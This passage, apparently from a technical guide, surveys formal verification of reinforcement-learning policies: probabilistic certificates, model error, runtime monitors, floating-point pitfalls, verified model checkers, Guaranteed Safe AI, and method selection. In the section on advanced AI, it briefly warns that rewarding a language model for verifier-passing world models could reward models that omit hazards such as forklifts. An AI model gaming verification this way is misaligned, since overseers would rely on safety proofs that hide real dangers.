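To compute the expected next value of W, the check needs the transition probabilities. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla proved in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) that samples can't fully replace these probabilities, even for finite models. Suppose a policy can reach its goal only through a transition with probability one in a million. It takes about 3 million samples to have a 95% chance of observing this transition. Until it is observed, the data fit a model in which the goal is unreachable just as well. Without a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities, we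 can't calculate how many samples are enough.

The problem is solvable if the user knows a lower bound on all positive transition probabilities. Akshay and colleagues then estimate the transition probabilities and compute the expected hitting time of the goal in the estimated model. This too is a negated value function, with a penalty of 1 per step and no discounting, so it falls by exactly 1 in expectation at each step in that model. For the stable queue, the expected hitting time would be 5n, which is a valid certificate.

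Let M be the longest expected hitting time in the estimated model, and η the sum of all the errors in its probabilities. In the real MDP, the function still falls by at least 1 − Mη per step, so it is a valid certificate if η is below 1/M. These are some of the results from seven small models:

| Model | η | M | Guaranteed fall | Smallest actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.010 | 5.0 | 0.950 | 0.998 |
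| Chain | 0.010 | 15.7 | 0.843 | 0.997 |
| Cycle with forward probability 0.01 | 0.0167 | 200 | −2.333 | 0.500 |
| Sparse model with 100 states | 0.010 | 10,667 | −105.667 | 0.958 |

The certificate was valid for all seven models, but the guarantee covered only four. A user with only a simulator could not compute the last column, which requires the true probabilities. The worst-case guarantee also takes a very large number of samples. If every positive probability is at least 0.1 and the goal is up to five steps away, η must be below about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which would take on the order of 10¹⁴ samples.

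The same argument shows how sensitive a discounted certificate is to model errors. For H = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the first design's guaranteed decrease holds only if η is below about 4 × 10⁻⁹. With the undiscounted hitting time, errors can be up to 0.001.

Other researchers have used learned value functions to show that a controlled system is stable, meaning that it settles at a target state. With an ordinary training cost and no noise, the value function (here an expected cost) changes from one step to the next by

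V(s′) − V(s) = (1 − γ)V(s′) − cost(s)

The value function therefore falls only where the current cost is greater than (1 − γ)V(s′). Abate and colleagues choose their rewards so that the corresponding condition always holds, but an ordinary training cost doesn't guarantee it. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) discusses the system x′ = 2x + u with cost x² + u². At γ = 0.3, the optimal policy multiplies x by 1.08 at every step, so x grows without limit even though the discounted cost is finite.

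To get a function that does fall, Long and colleagues add a second trained network to the value function. They also require only that a weighted average of the function's values over the next 15 or 20 steps is lower than its current value. For policies from standard training algorithms, this condition held at all 10,000 sampled states of a pendulum task and all 1,000,000 of a cart-and-pole task. It could still fail between the samples, and Long and colleagues say that formally proving it for such policies remains difficult with existing tools. They did obtain formal proofs for systems where they trained the policy and the certificate together.

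The stability theorem in *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (2026) includes one term for error in the estimated fall and another for errors in the policy's input. The theorem applies only while the policy stays fixed.

When a learned W fails the check, it is hard to tell whether the policy or the learning is at fault, and Abate and colleagues leave this question open. The Bellman equation offers a first test. Let V̂ be the learned value function under the first design, and let e(s) = V̂(s) − γE[V̂(s′)] be its error in the Bellman equation at a state outside U. Then W falls by

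(1 − γ)E[V̂(s′)] − e(s)

The checker already computes E[V̂(s′)], so e(s) requires no extra computation. If e(s) is large, more training at that state may help. If e(s) is close to zero but W still hardly falls, the expected next value must be small, so the policy either takes very long to reach U from there or may never reach it. Simulating runs from that state can help distinguish these cases. At γ = 0.99, the check tolerates an error of about 0.5 where the expected next value is 50, but only 0.00004 where it is 0.004. Learned certificates are therefore most likely to fail far from the goal.

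A finite grid would be a good place to try this before moving to continuous state spaces. One could learn V from sampled runs, check W at every product state, and compare V with the exact solution. Paths of 1,000 steps would test whether the decreases remain despite the learning error, and policies with satisfaction probabilities such as 0.9999 would test whether the invariant includes rare failures. A bad policy can't pass if the invariant is complete and the check uses exact arithmetic, so the experiment would measure how often the check rejects good policies.

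## Judging the result: wrong models, wrong arithmetic, wrong checkers

A proof that is correct for the model may not hold for the robot. The model's probabilities may be inaccurate, or the network may compute slightly different numbers on the robot than those used in the proof. The checking software may also have a bug, or the formula may contain a mistake. A reviewer has to consider all of these before accepting a verdict.

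### How much a wrong probability matters

The s0/s1 robot with the fast action reaches its goal with probability 0.832, assuming it falls into the hole from s0 with probability 0.10. If the true probability of that fall is 0.12, the result drops to 0.811. The effect is small because runs average only about 2.2 steps, so the robot rarely takes the risky step more than once.

Small model errors matter more over long runs. Suppose a robot's wheel locks with probability 0.001 at each step, and the model leaves this out. Over 1,000 steps, the robot fails with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63, even if the model gives a failure probability of 0.

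If the model misplaces at most a share d of the probability at each step, a result with a deadline of T steps is off by at most d · T. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01 over 1,000 steps, d must therefore be at most 0.00001. To show with 95% confidence that an unmodelled event is that rare, a tester must observe about 300,000 steps without one. This bound doesn't exist for results without a deadline, as the example of the patrolling robot showed.

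### Proving a result for a whole set of models

One way to handle model error is to replace each uncertain probability with a range. If tests put the probability of the fall between 0.08 and 0.12, a model checker can solve for the worst and best cases, as it did for cells of a continuous space. The robot then reaches its goal with probability between 0.811 and 0.854. This assumes that the true value lies in the range and that the model contains every possible event. The modeller can account for missing events by adding a transition from every state to failure, with a probability between 0 and d.

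Separate ranges can be too pessimistic when one unknown quantity affects several probabilities. Suppose a robot crosses two bridges in a crosswind. It falls from the first with probability u and from the second with probability 0.2 − u, where u depends on the wind and lies between 0 and 0.2. With a separate range for each bridge, the worst case is 0.2 on both, which gives a failure probability of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. But no single wind makes both probabilities 0.2. With one shared u, the failure probability is at most 0.2.

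A parametric MDP represents such shared unknowns as parameters. In September 2026, Mallik and Žikelić extended supermartingale certificates to these models. They add the parameters u to the state and keep them constant throughout a run. The certificate becomes a function V(s, u), and its conditions must hold for every u in a given range, so the user doesn't need to know the true value. The method doesn't cover parameters that change during a run, such as the grip of a floor that gets wet. The search for V also requires polynomial dynamics and noise with known moments (its mean, mean square and so on).

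One test of the method used a one-dimensional random walk that starts between 2 and 3 and should reach 90 with probability at least 0.9. The program divides the parameter range into boxes. For each box, it tries to prove either that some policy meets the requirement or that every policy misses the target with probability at least 0.1, and it halves the boxes it can't decide. When the unknown parameter was a constant push, the program decided 85% of the range in 91 seconds but did not reach 87.5% within 15 minutes. The program also chose its own polynomial policy, so the method doesn't yet apply directly to a trained ReLU network.

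### Monitoring the certificate while the system runs

The real system may also move outside the set of models after deployment. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, by Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), describes a monitor that tracks a single run and raises an alarm when the certificate no longer seems to fall as it should. The certificate only has to fall on average, so a single rise doesn't prove that it has failed. The monitor therefore accumulates evidence by betting against the certificate.

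In their example, a robot starts 10 units from its target. At each step it moves 0.01 closer with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips back by 0.01. The certificate is the distance, which falls by 0.005 per step on average. The monitor works as follows:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. After each step, compute a score, here 0.75 for a slip and −0.25 for a forward move. The average score is 0 if the certificate is right.
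3. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λ · score, where λ is a stake between 0 and 1 chosen before the step. With λ = 0.2, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.15 and a forward move by 0.95.
4. Raise the alarm if the wealth reaches 20.

While the certificate holds, the wealth never rises on average, whatever the stakes. The wealth therefore reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20, by the same argument that bounded the queue's chance of growing to 30. This limits the chance of a false alarm to at most 5% however long the monitor runs, even if the wealth is checked after every step.

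The wealth typically reaches 20 after about 70 steps if the slip probability rises to 0.5, and after about 500 steps if it rises only to 0.3. At 0.3, the distance still falls by 0.004 per step on average, so the robot still reaches its target almost surely. An alarm therefore shows that the old proof no longer applies, but the robot may still succeed.

The method assumes that the monitor observes the full state at fixed intervals and can limit in advance how far the certificate could fall before the next observation. Giacobbe and colleagues tested it on systems with known faults, with 50 runs each. One version chose its stakes by weighting all past scores equally, and another gave more weight to scores from nearby states:

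| System and fault | Alarms, equal weights | Alarms, nearby states | Median delay in observations, nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 0 | 50 | 3,043 |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 0 | 50 | 732 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 0 | 34 | 28,507 |
| Linear controller, 5% feedback loss | 19 | 16 | under half alarmed |
| Linear controller, 20% feedback loss | 50 | 50 | 2,264 |

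Equal weights failed for the building because the certificate's condition is violated only in some regions and holds on average along the run. With a 5% feedback loss, the condition fails at every step, yet each version raised an alarm in fewer than half of the runs. For a violation of this size, the paper's theorem guarantees an alarm with 95% probability only after about 525,000 observations.

The monitors were also run on 16 neural certificates from Badings and colleagues under changed dynamics. When they tested only whether the certificate rises on average, the version that gives nearby states more weight raised an alarm in 43% of runs, compared with 11% for the version with equal weights. Some of the runs without an alarm may have contained no violation, but the results still show that the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a certificate still holds. A delay of 28,507 observations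 is acceptable for detecting slow wear but too long to catch a sudden fault.

### The network on paper and the network on the chip

Proofs that use SMT solvers, mixed-integer programs or Lipschitz constants usually treat the network as a function on real numbers. The deployed network rounds its results, so the outcome can depend on the order of the operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, but (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1. Two chips that add up a neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore give the highest score to different actions. COOL-MC avoids the real-number assumption by running the network itself, but its result covers another machine only if that machine picks the same actions.

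For a finite model, the checker can record the gap between the two highest scores in each state. If rounding changes each score by at most e, a gap above 2e guarantees the same action on both machines. Where the gap is smaller, the modeller can keep both actions in the model and compute the worst case.

An error of e in a continuous action raises the expected next value of a certificate V by at most L_V · L_fu · e. The line-following robot's ordinary certificate for p = 0.99 has L_V = 198 and L_fu = 1, and its smallest expected decrease is 0.2. A 32-bit rounding error of 0.0000001 reduces that decrease by at most 0.00002. But if an engineer compresses the output to 8 bits, with actions between −0.5 and 0.5, the error can reach 0.002 and the bound on the increase becomes 0.39. This is more than 0.2, so the check would no longer prove anything, even though the robot would behave almost as before.

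The certificate also needs enough precision. In one of Mallik and Žikelić's examples, the random walk moves at least 0.1 towards its target at every step, so it arrives within 880 steps. Their program proved that it arrives using V = 0.5u − 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ · s, where u is between 0.25 and 0.5. V falls by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ per step. The proof is valid in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit numbers can't represent a fall that small.

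### Who checks the checker

Model checkers sometimes contain errors. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration has an omission that shows up on only one of 78 benchmark models, and that the model checker mcsta diverges on some inputs when it computes expected rewards by interval iteration. Testing on a few models would probably miss both faults.

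One defence is to have the solver output a certificate that a much simpler program can check. For reachability in finite MDPs, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*. For the s0/s1 robot with the fast action, it could look like this:

| State | Lower bound | Upper bound | Steps to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
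| s0 | 0.831 | 0.834 | 2 |
| s1 | 0.924 | 0.926 | 1 |
| goal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| hole | 0 | 0 | infinite |

The checker substitutes each column into the reachability equations once. For the upper bounds, it gets 0.9 × 0.926 = 0.8334 at s0 and 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.834 = 0.9251 at s1. Neither is above its stated value, so both bounds are valid. For the lower bounds, it gets 0.8316 and 0.92465, and neither is below its stated value.

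The lower bounds also need the last column. Without it, the two corridors that lead only to each other could again both keep a value of 1. The checker requires every state with a positive lower bound to have a finite step count at least 1 higher than that of some next state. The two corridors can't both meet this requirement, because each would need a higher count than the other.

Chatterjee and colleagues added these certificates to Storm and proved a separate checker correct in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. The certificate checker uses exact fractions. Ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid certificates because of rounding, so the team changed it to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and to mix each new value with the old one. Their solvers produced valid certificates for 396 of 447 benchmark problems.

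Producing a certificate typically took up to twice as long as an uncertified run when using exact arithmetic, and 1.5 to 4 times as long when using interval iteration. Including the verified checker roughly doubled the total time of the exact method. The checker usually took less than 30 seconds for models with up to a million states. Above 10 million states, producing the certificate usually exceeded the 15-minute limit.

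The other defence is to prove the solver itself correct. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2023), in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, did this for several algorithms that compute discounted rewards, in about 13,000 lines of definitions and proofs. Exact fractions grow longer with every iteration, so their exact value iteration solved only 24 of 47 planning problems within four hours each. A floating-point version solved 41, but without the guarantee of correctness. They restored the guarantee by running a fast unverified solver first and a single verified iteration at the end, and this solved up to 40.

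Kohlen and colleagues removed most of this overhead for reachability. They proved interval iteration correct down to low-level code that rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up. On 49 problems with 1 million to 100 million states, their code was about as fast as unverified implementations. The proof doesn't guarantee that the two bounds meet, but the user can see the gap between them, and on these problems it always shrank to the required 0.000001.

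Large models described by separate variables need other algorithms. In *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024), Schäffeler and Abdulaziz proved the main algorithm correct and used a verified checker for the answers of an unverified linear-programming solver.

None of these proofs covers the translation of a PRISM file into an MDP, or the construction of the induced chain from a trained network. The second gap matters for a learned policy because an error in the input conversion can produce a certified answer about the wrong chain. A quick test is to draw some states at random, run the deployed network on them, and compare its actions and their outcomes with the corresponding transitions in the chain. If the requirement is an LTL formula, someone also has to check its reduction to reachability.

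### Can this work for advanced AI?

Some researchers want guarantees of this kind for far more capable AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues describe systems with a quantitative safety guarantee, such as an upper bound on the probability of a violation. A verifier derives the guarantee from a world model and a safety specification. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up its Safeguarded AI programme around the same idea.

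The case for this approach is strongest where testing is likely to miss failures. A system that acts in many situations will meet some that nobody tested, and a rare catastrophe may not appear in any practical number of test runs. A proof covers every situation in the model. It can be simple to check even if the system it describes is complex, as the certificates for Storm show. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for a world model with only as much detail as the specification needs, and with conservative assumptions about effects that are hard to model.

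Critics answer that nobody can write an adequate model or specification for an open environment. A conservative model has to allow for everything that might matter, and the more it allows, the weaker the bound becomes. Even in the fruit game, slightly uncertain die probabilities gave a very wide range for the best chance of winning. The probabilities in a model of how people react to an AI's advice would be much less certain than those of a die. The specification is no easier to write, because there is no agreed labelling function that marks states as "harm" the way a map can mark a stairwell.

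Existing proofs support the proponents only for confined tasks with small models or small networks. Such methods could verify a component with a narrow interface, such as a controller that can only open and close a valve. The dispute is therefore largely about how much useful work an advanced system could do through such narrow interfaces. The critics currently have the better argument about agents that act freely on the internet.

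Delgrange (February 2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, accepts much of the criticism. He considers explicit finite models impractical in open-ended domains, and he thinks training a policy first and verifying it later is too brittle when goals and environments change. He proposes that the agent learn, and keep updating, a model that a verifier can check. In a new situation, a language model would write a small world model in a language such as PRISM. A model checker would test it against the specification and return any counterexamples, and the language model would revise the world model. The agent would then act, collect data and repeat the process.

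For example, a delivery robot trained in a warehouse's main corridor may find a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, because the robot has never seen the forklifts there. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has enough data. This requires a reliable estimate of the model's error in places the robot has hardly visited, and Delgrange says current estimates are conservative and often assume fixed data. The error bounds in his earlier work with Nowé and Pérez were too loose to constrain any probability.

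The proposal has no experiments yet. It includes rewarding the language model when its programs pass verification. This could reward programs that leave out hazards, since a warehouse model without forklifts is easier to verify than one with them. To prevent this, the reward would also have to depend on how well the program predicts new data.

### An acceptance checklist

1. Confirm that the deployed weights, input conversion, action rule and number format are the ones in the proof.
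2. Read the formula and labels, and see how they performed on an idle policy and on short handwritten runs.
3. Ask where each transition probability comes from, and over what range of values the verdict still holds.
4. List what the model leaves out, and multiply the chance of each omission per step by the number of steps in the deployment.
5. Check whether the result is a sound bound or a confidence guarantee. For a guarantee, ask who fixed the number of runs and when.
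6. Have an independent checker confirm the result in exact arithmetic or with safe rounding, and list the steps that it doesn't cover.
7. Compare the distance between the result and the limit with the sum of the errors from points 3 to 6. Reject the verdict if the errors could use up that distance.
8. Agree on what will be monitored, what happens after an alarm, and which changes to the system require a new proof.

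## Choosing a method: what each costs as the problem grows

Each verification method becomes slow for a different reason, so the best choice depends on which part of the problem is large. Set-based reachability has its own row in the table because it can handle more dimensions than a grid of cells but gives no probabilities. The sizes listed come from published experiments, and other teams may have handled larger cases.

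| Method | State spaces | What must be known | Guarantee | What drives the cost | Largest case | If verification fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | finite | all transition probabilities | satisfaction probability, up to solver error | states the policy can reach | 27,856 states with a trained network, up to 100 million without one | no verdict if time or memory runs out |
| Partial exploration | finite, and countable if decisive | probabilities at each visited state | lower and upper bounds | states that hold most of the probability | 26.6 million states, no network | undecided while the limit lies between the bounds |
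| Predicate abstraction | finite, integer variables | explicit rules for each action | bounds on the probability of reaching an unsafe state | predicates, size of the network | 8 blocks, two layers of 32 neurons | undecided while the limit lies between the bounds |
| Simulation | any | a simulator | confidence guarantee | number and length of runs | almost 150 million states | too few runs or a bad policy, and the failure count helps to tell which |
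| Cell abstraction | continuous, bounded | bounds on the probabilities from each cell | upper bound on failure, sometimes also a lower one | cells, so dimensions | 4 variables, 7 steps | often too coarse, and only a lower bound above the limit refutes the policy |
| Set-based reachability | continuous | equations of motion, limits on disturbances | no permitted disturbance causes a failure before the deadline | growth of the sets, size of the starting region | 12 variables, 50 steps | no verdict without a confirmed failing run |
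| Trained or template certificate | countable, continuous | equations and noise distribution | probability of at least p, no deadline needed | dimensions and Lipschitz constants, or template coefficients | 3 variables, and 4 in half of the attempts | no evidence against the policy |
| Value-function certificate | all in theory, finite in experiments | transition probabilities | almost sure | states, longest expected wait | at most 2,800 product states | refutes the policy if the model is finite and the values exact, otherwise no verdict |

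### How the costs grow

An extra variable can multiply the number of states in an exact solution and the number of cells in a grid. Predicate abstraction may need no new predicates if the variable doesn't affect safety, and simulation only has to update one more number at each step. According to Abate, algorithms for building abstractions either take a long time to produce a small one or quickly produce a very large one.

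Polynomial certificates need no grid, but the number of coefficients grows quickly with the degree and the number of variables. For one system with two variables, Cao and colleagues proved a success probability of at least 0.15 with a polynomial of degree 8 in about 2.5 seconds. Raising that bound to 0.65 took degree 16 and about 18 seconds. A polynomial of degree 16 has up to 153 coefficients in two variables and 74,613 in six.

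Exact solution and simulation only run the network, so a network with ten times as many weights takes roughly ten times as long per state or step. The time can grow much faster for methods that reason about the weights. Marzari and colleagues note that the time for exact checks grows exponentially with the network's size in the worst case. Transformers are a further problem for many verifiers, which assume a piecewise-linear form that attention and softmax don't fit. Exact solution and simulation are therefore sensible methods to consider first for a large or unusual network.

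A lower limit on the failure probability mainly affects simulation, which needs more runs to check it. An exact method solves the same Markov chain whatever the limit, but its solver needs a smaller tolerance when the limit is low.

A longer deadline makes simulation proportionally slower. It can affect set-based tools more, because their approximation errors build up from step to step. Unlike certificates, these tools can't provide guarantees without a deadline, and *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery controller, gives this buildup of errors as the reason.

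### Comparisons on the same problems

Marzari and colleagues reproduce a comparison of programs that search for every input on which a network picks an unsafe action. On VCAS, a task in which an aircraft avoids another by climbing or descending, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. PREMAP, which approximates the unsafe region with linear bounds, covered 90.8% of it in 12.8 seconds. RF-ProVe, which relies on sampling, covered 90.5% in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%.

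The table adds a second sampling method, ε-ProVe, and three other tasks, for which the survey lists no exact results:

| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 12.8 s, 90.8% | 0.65 s, 90.5% | 0.3 s, 90.5% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 32.4 s, 75.5% | 2 s, 76.5% | 4.5 s, 76.8% |
| Landing a spacecraft | 85.4 s, 75.1% | 12.2 s, 76.5% | 59 s, 75.6% |
| Rejoining a formation in flight | 656 s, 78.7% | 260 s, 85.0% | 66 s, 90.1% |

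RF-ProVe was over 40 times as fast as PREMAP on VCAS but only 1.4 times as fast on the spacecraft task, so the speed-up on one task is a poor predictor of the speed-up on another. Marzari also helped develop both sampling methods, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. A map that misses a tenth of the unsafe inputs can help engineers debug a policy, but it can't prove that the policy is safe.

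These are all step-wise checks. For closed-loop checks, Sasaki and colleagues describe a yearly competition that has now run eight times and uses shared problems. Marzari and colleagues' finding that closed-loop checks have no standard benchmark is therefore a little too strong. They attribute the lack to the difficulty of modelling dynamics, uncertainty and requirements over time. However, the competition compares only set-based tools, and its problems have no probabilities. Most of its controllers learned by imitating a conventional controller, and only the docking and navigation controllers are explicitly described as products of reinforcement learning.

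CORA decided each case of the competition's closed-loop vertical collision avoidance problem in about 0.2 seconds or less, compared with 6,352 seconds for the exact step-wise search, even though closed-loop checks are usually harder. The closed-loop problem covers only ten steps, a 4-foot range of starting altitudes and one climb rate at a time, and it fixes how the pilot responds to each advisory. The step-wise search had to find every unsafe input. So how much a check has to cover can affect its running time more than whether it is step-wise or closed-loop.

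Tools for random environments are harder to compare. The *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* on stochastic models described them as early-stage and proposed minimal problems that all of them could run. Two years later, the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) was still introducing simplified problems for tools that had not been directly comparable. As of early October 2026, no published experiment seems to run all the methods in the first table on the same policy.

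Cao and colleagues compare semidefinite programming with a loop of training and checking as ways to find a certificate. On a linear system with two variables and p = 0.8, semidefinite programming found polynomial certificates in less than a second, while the loop took between 14 and 65 seconds when it succeeded. On a system whose dynamics include a sine, semidefinite programming did not apply, and the loop proved p = 0.6 in 47 to 183 seconds. Polynomials are therefore worth trying first where they apply.

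### A decision procedure

1. Can the states be listed? Multiply the numbers of values of all the variables, including any policy memory and the automaton, and estimate how many combinations the policy can reach. At the speeds in Gross's bridge study and Gross and Spieker's grid world, building a chain with a million states would take between half an hour and a day. If that is acceptable, plan an exact solution. If the model is finite but larger, try partial exploration when a few states hold most of the probability, and predicate abstraction when the network is small and many states behave alike.
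2. Is the transition law known? If there is only a simulator, use simulation and give the requirement a deadline. If the probabilities are known only within ranges, carry the ranges through the proof.
3. Does the requirement say "almost surely", or does it set a number? On a finite chain, a graph search settles "almost surely". On an infinite one, look for a certificate. A number calls for a solver, a certificate with a probability bound, or simulation.
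4. How rare is the failure of interest? For a limit of q, simulation needs about 3/q failure-free runs for 95% confidence. If there is time for that many and a confidence guarantee is acceptable, simulation is usually the easiest choice.
5. How many dimensions does a continuous state space have? With two or three, cells and trained certificates are both realistic. Four is about the limit of current experiments with probabilities. Above that, consider a set-based proof with a deadline, or a smaller model.

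### A maintenance planner

The states of the three-bridge planner can be listed, and its transition probabilities are known. The requirement is a numerical bound, for example that the probability of a bridge failing within 20 years is at most 5%. Solving the problem exactly took 51 seconds, so the last two questions don't need to be answered.

They do arise for a larger planner. Each bridge has ten possible conditions, so adding a bridge can multiply the number of states by ten. The chain for three bridges has about eight transitions per state, a factor of two per bridge, so adding a bridge may multiply the number of transitions by twenty. The running time would rise to between 9 and 17 minutes with four bridges, and to between 14 hours and 5 days with six, depending on whether it grows with the number of states or the number of transitions.

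Estimating a probability by simulation to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs, or about 369,000 calls to the network with 20 yearly decisions per run. If a simulated step takes as long as adding one state to the chain, this takes about 11 minutes, whatever the number of bridges. Simulation would become faster than the exact solution at about four or five bridges. But checking a failure limit of one in a million would take about 30 hours of simulation, so the exact solution would remain faster up to five bridges.

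Partial exploration may be the better choice for a large planner if most bridges stay in good condition most of the time. It would also still give a sound bound, rather than one that holds only with a stated confidence.

### An unbounded queue

An unbounded queue has infinitely many states, but some questions about it involve only a few of them. Whether a queue of 10 customers grows to 30 before it empties depends only on lengths 0 to 30. A solver can therefore use a finite chain with 31 states to compute the probability, even though it is only about 0.00004.

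Whether the queue empties infinitely often depends on every queue length, so simulation alone can't settle it. The transition law is known and the requirement must hold almost surely, so the procedure leads to a certificate, and the linear template W(n) = an + b is the natural one to try first. A value-function certificate would not work because the waiting times have no common bound.

With several queues, most of the computation comes from the policy. A linear template for three queues has only four coefficients, but if the policy network receives each queue length capped at 100, the checker has to evaluate the network on 101³ inputs, about a million. If the search fails, the next step is to try a richer template, such as a polynomial or a lexicographic certificate.

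### A six-dimensional vehicle

One of the problems in Sasaki and colleagues' competition is a rotating rigid body, such as a spacecraft, with three variables for its orientation and three for its rotation speeds. A network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons must keep the body out of an unsafe set for 30 decisions, which span 3 seconds. Neither a fine grid nor a trained certificate is currently feasible with six variables, but three set-based tools took 3 to 7 seconds to prove that the network meets the requirement.

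Those proofs cover a starting region only 0.01 wide in each of the six variables. A region ten times as wide in every variable would contain a million boxes of that size. At the same speed, checking each box separately would take 5 to 12 weeks on one computer, or less than a day on 100. The tools may work with larger boxes, but this would need to be tested.

If the vehicle also has normally distributed noise, the proof can again cut off the tails. For one noise source and 30 steps, moving the cut-off from four standard deviations to six lowers the added failure probability from about 0.002 to 0.00000006, but the proof then has to cover noise 50% larger. The lower probability also holds only if the real noise follows the normal distribution that far out, which measurements can rarely confirm.

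A requirement without a deadline is harder to verify. If the three axes of rotation barely affect one another, an engineer can treat each as a separate two-variable problem and model the influence of the other axes as a bounded disturbance. This takes three grids of 10,000 cells each, which is manageable. If the axes interact strongly, simulation up to a deadline may be the only practical option.

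### Using methods together

Simulating a policy before attempting a proof can save a lot of time. CORA first simulates random runs and attempts a proof only if none of them fails. A few hundred runs will usually expose a policy that fails 1% of the time, and the team can then retrain it without waiting for a proof that can't succeed. Random runs can miss failures at the edges of the starting region. JuliaReach found failures in the airplane controller and one double-pendulum controller by starting with every variable at its highest value. A region with six variables has 64 corners, so trying them all takes little time.

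A set-based proof can also make a certificate easier to check. For the line-following robot, the set-based proof stopped at 0.21 metres from the line, just short of the 0.2-metre target. A certificate can complete the proof by covering only the positions between 0.2 and 0.21 metres. The function V(x) = 2|x| works there, and checking it takes one grid cell, compared with about 600 for the certificate that covered positions up to 1 metre.

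Step-wise tools can also contribute to a closed-loop proof. *Vancomycert* describes a method called VerSAILLE, which starts from a rule that a theorem prover has shown to keep the system safe forever. Any network that obeys the rule has the same guarantee, so a step-wise check that the network obeys it completes the proof.

For example, suppose the car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared can only hold its speed v or brake fully at each decision, and starts with enough room to stop. It will never hit the wall if it brakes whenever its distance to the wall is at most v²/10 plus the distance it covers before its next decision. At 20 metres per second, with a decision every 0.1 seconds, it must brake from 42 metres, so the earlier policy, which waited until 10 metres, fails this check. Engineers have to prove the rule only once, and can then check each retrained network against it without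 analysing the car's motion again.
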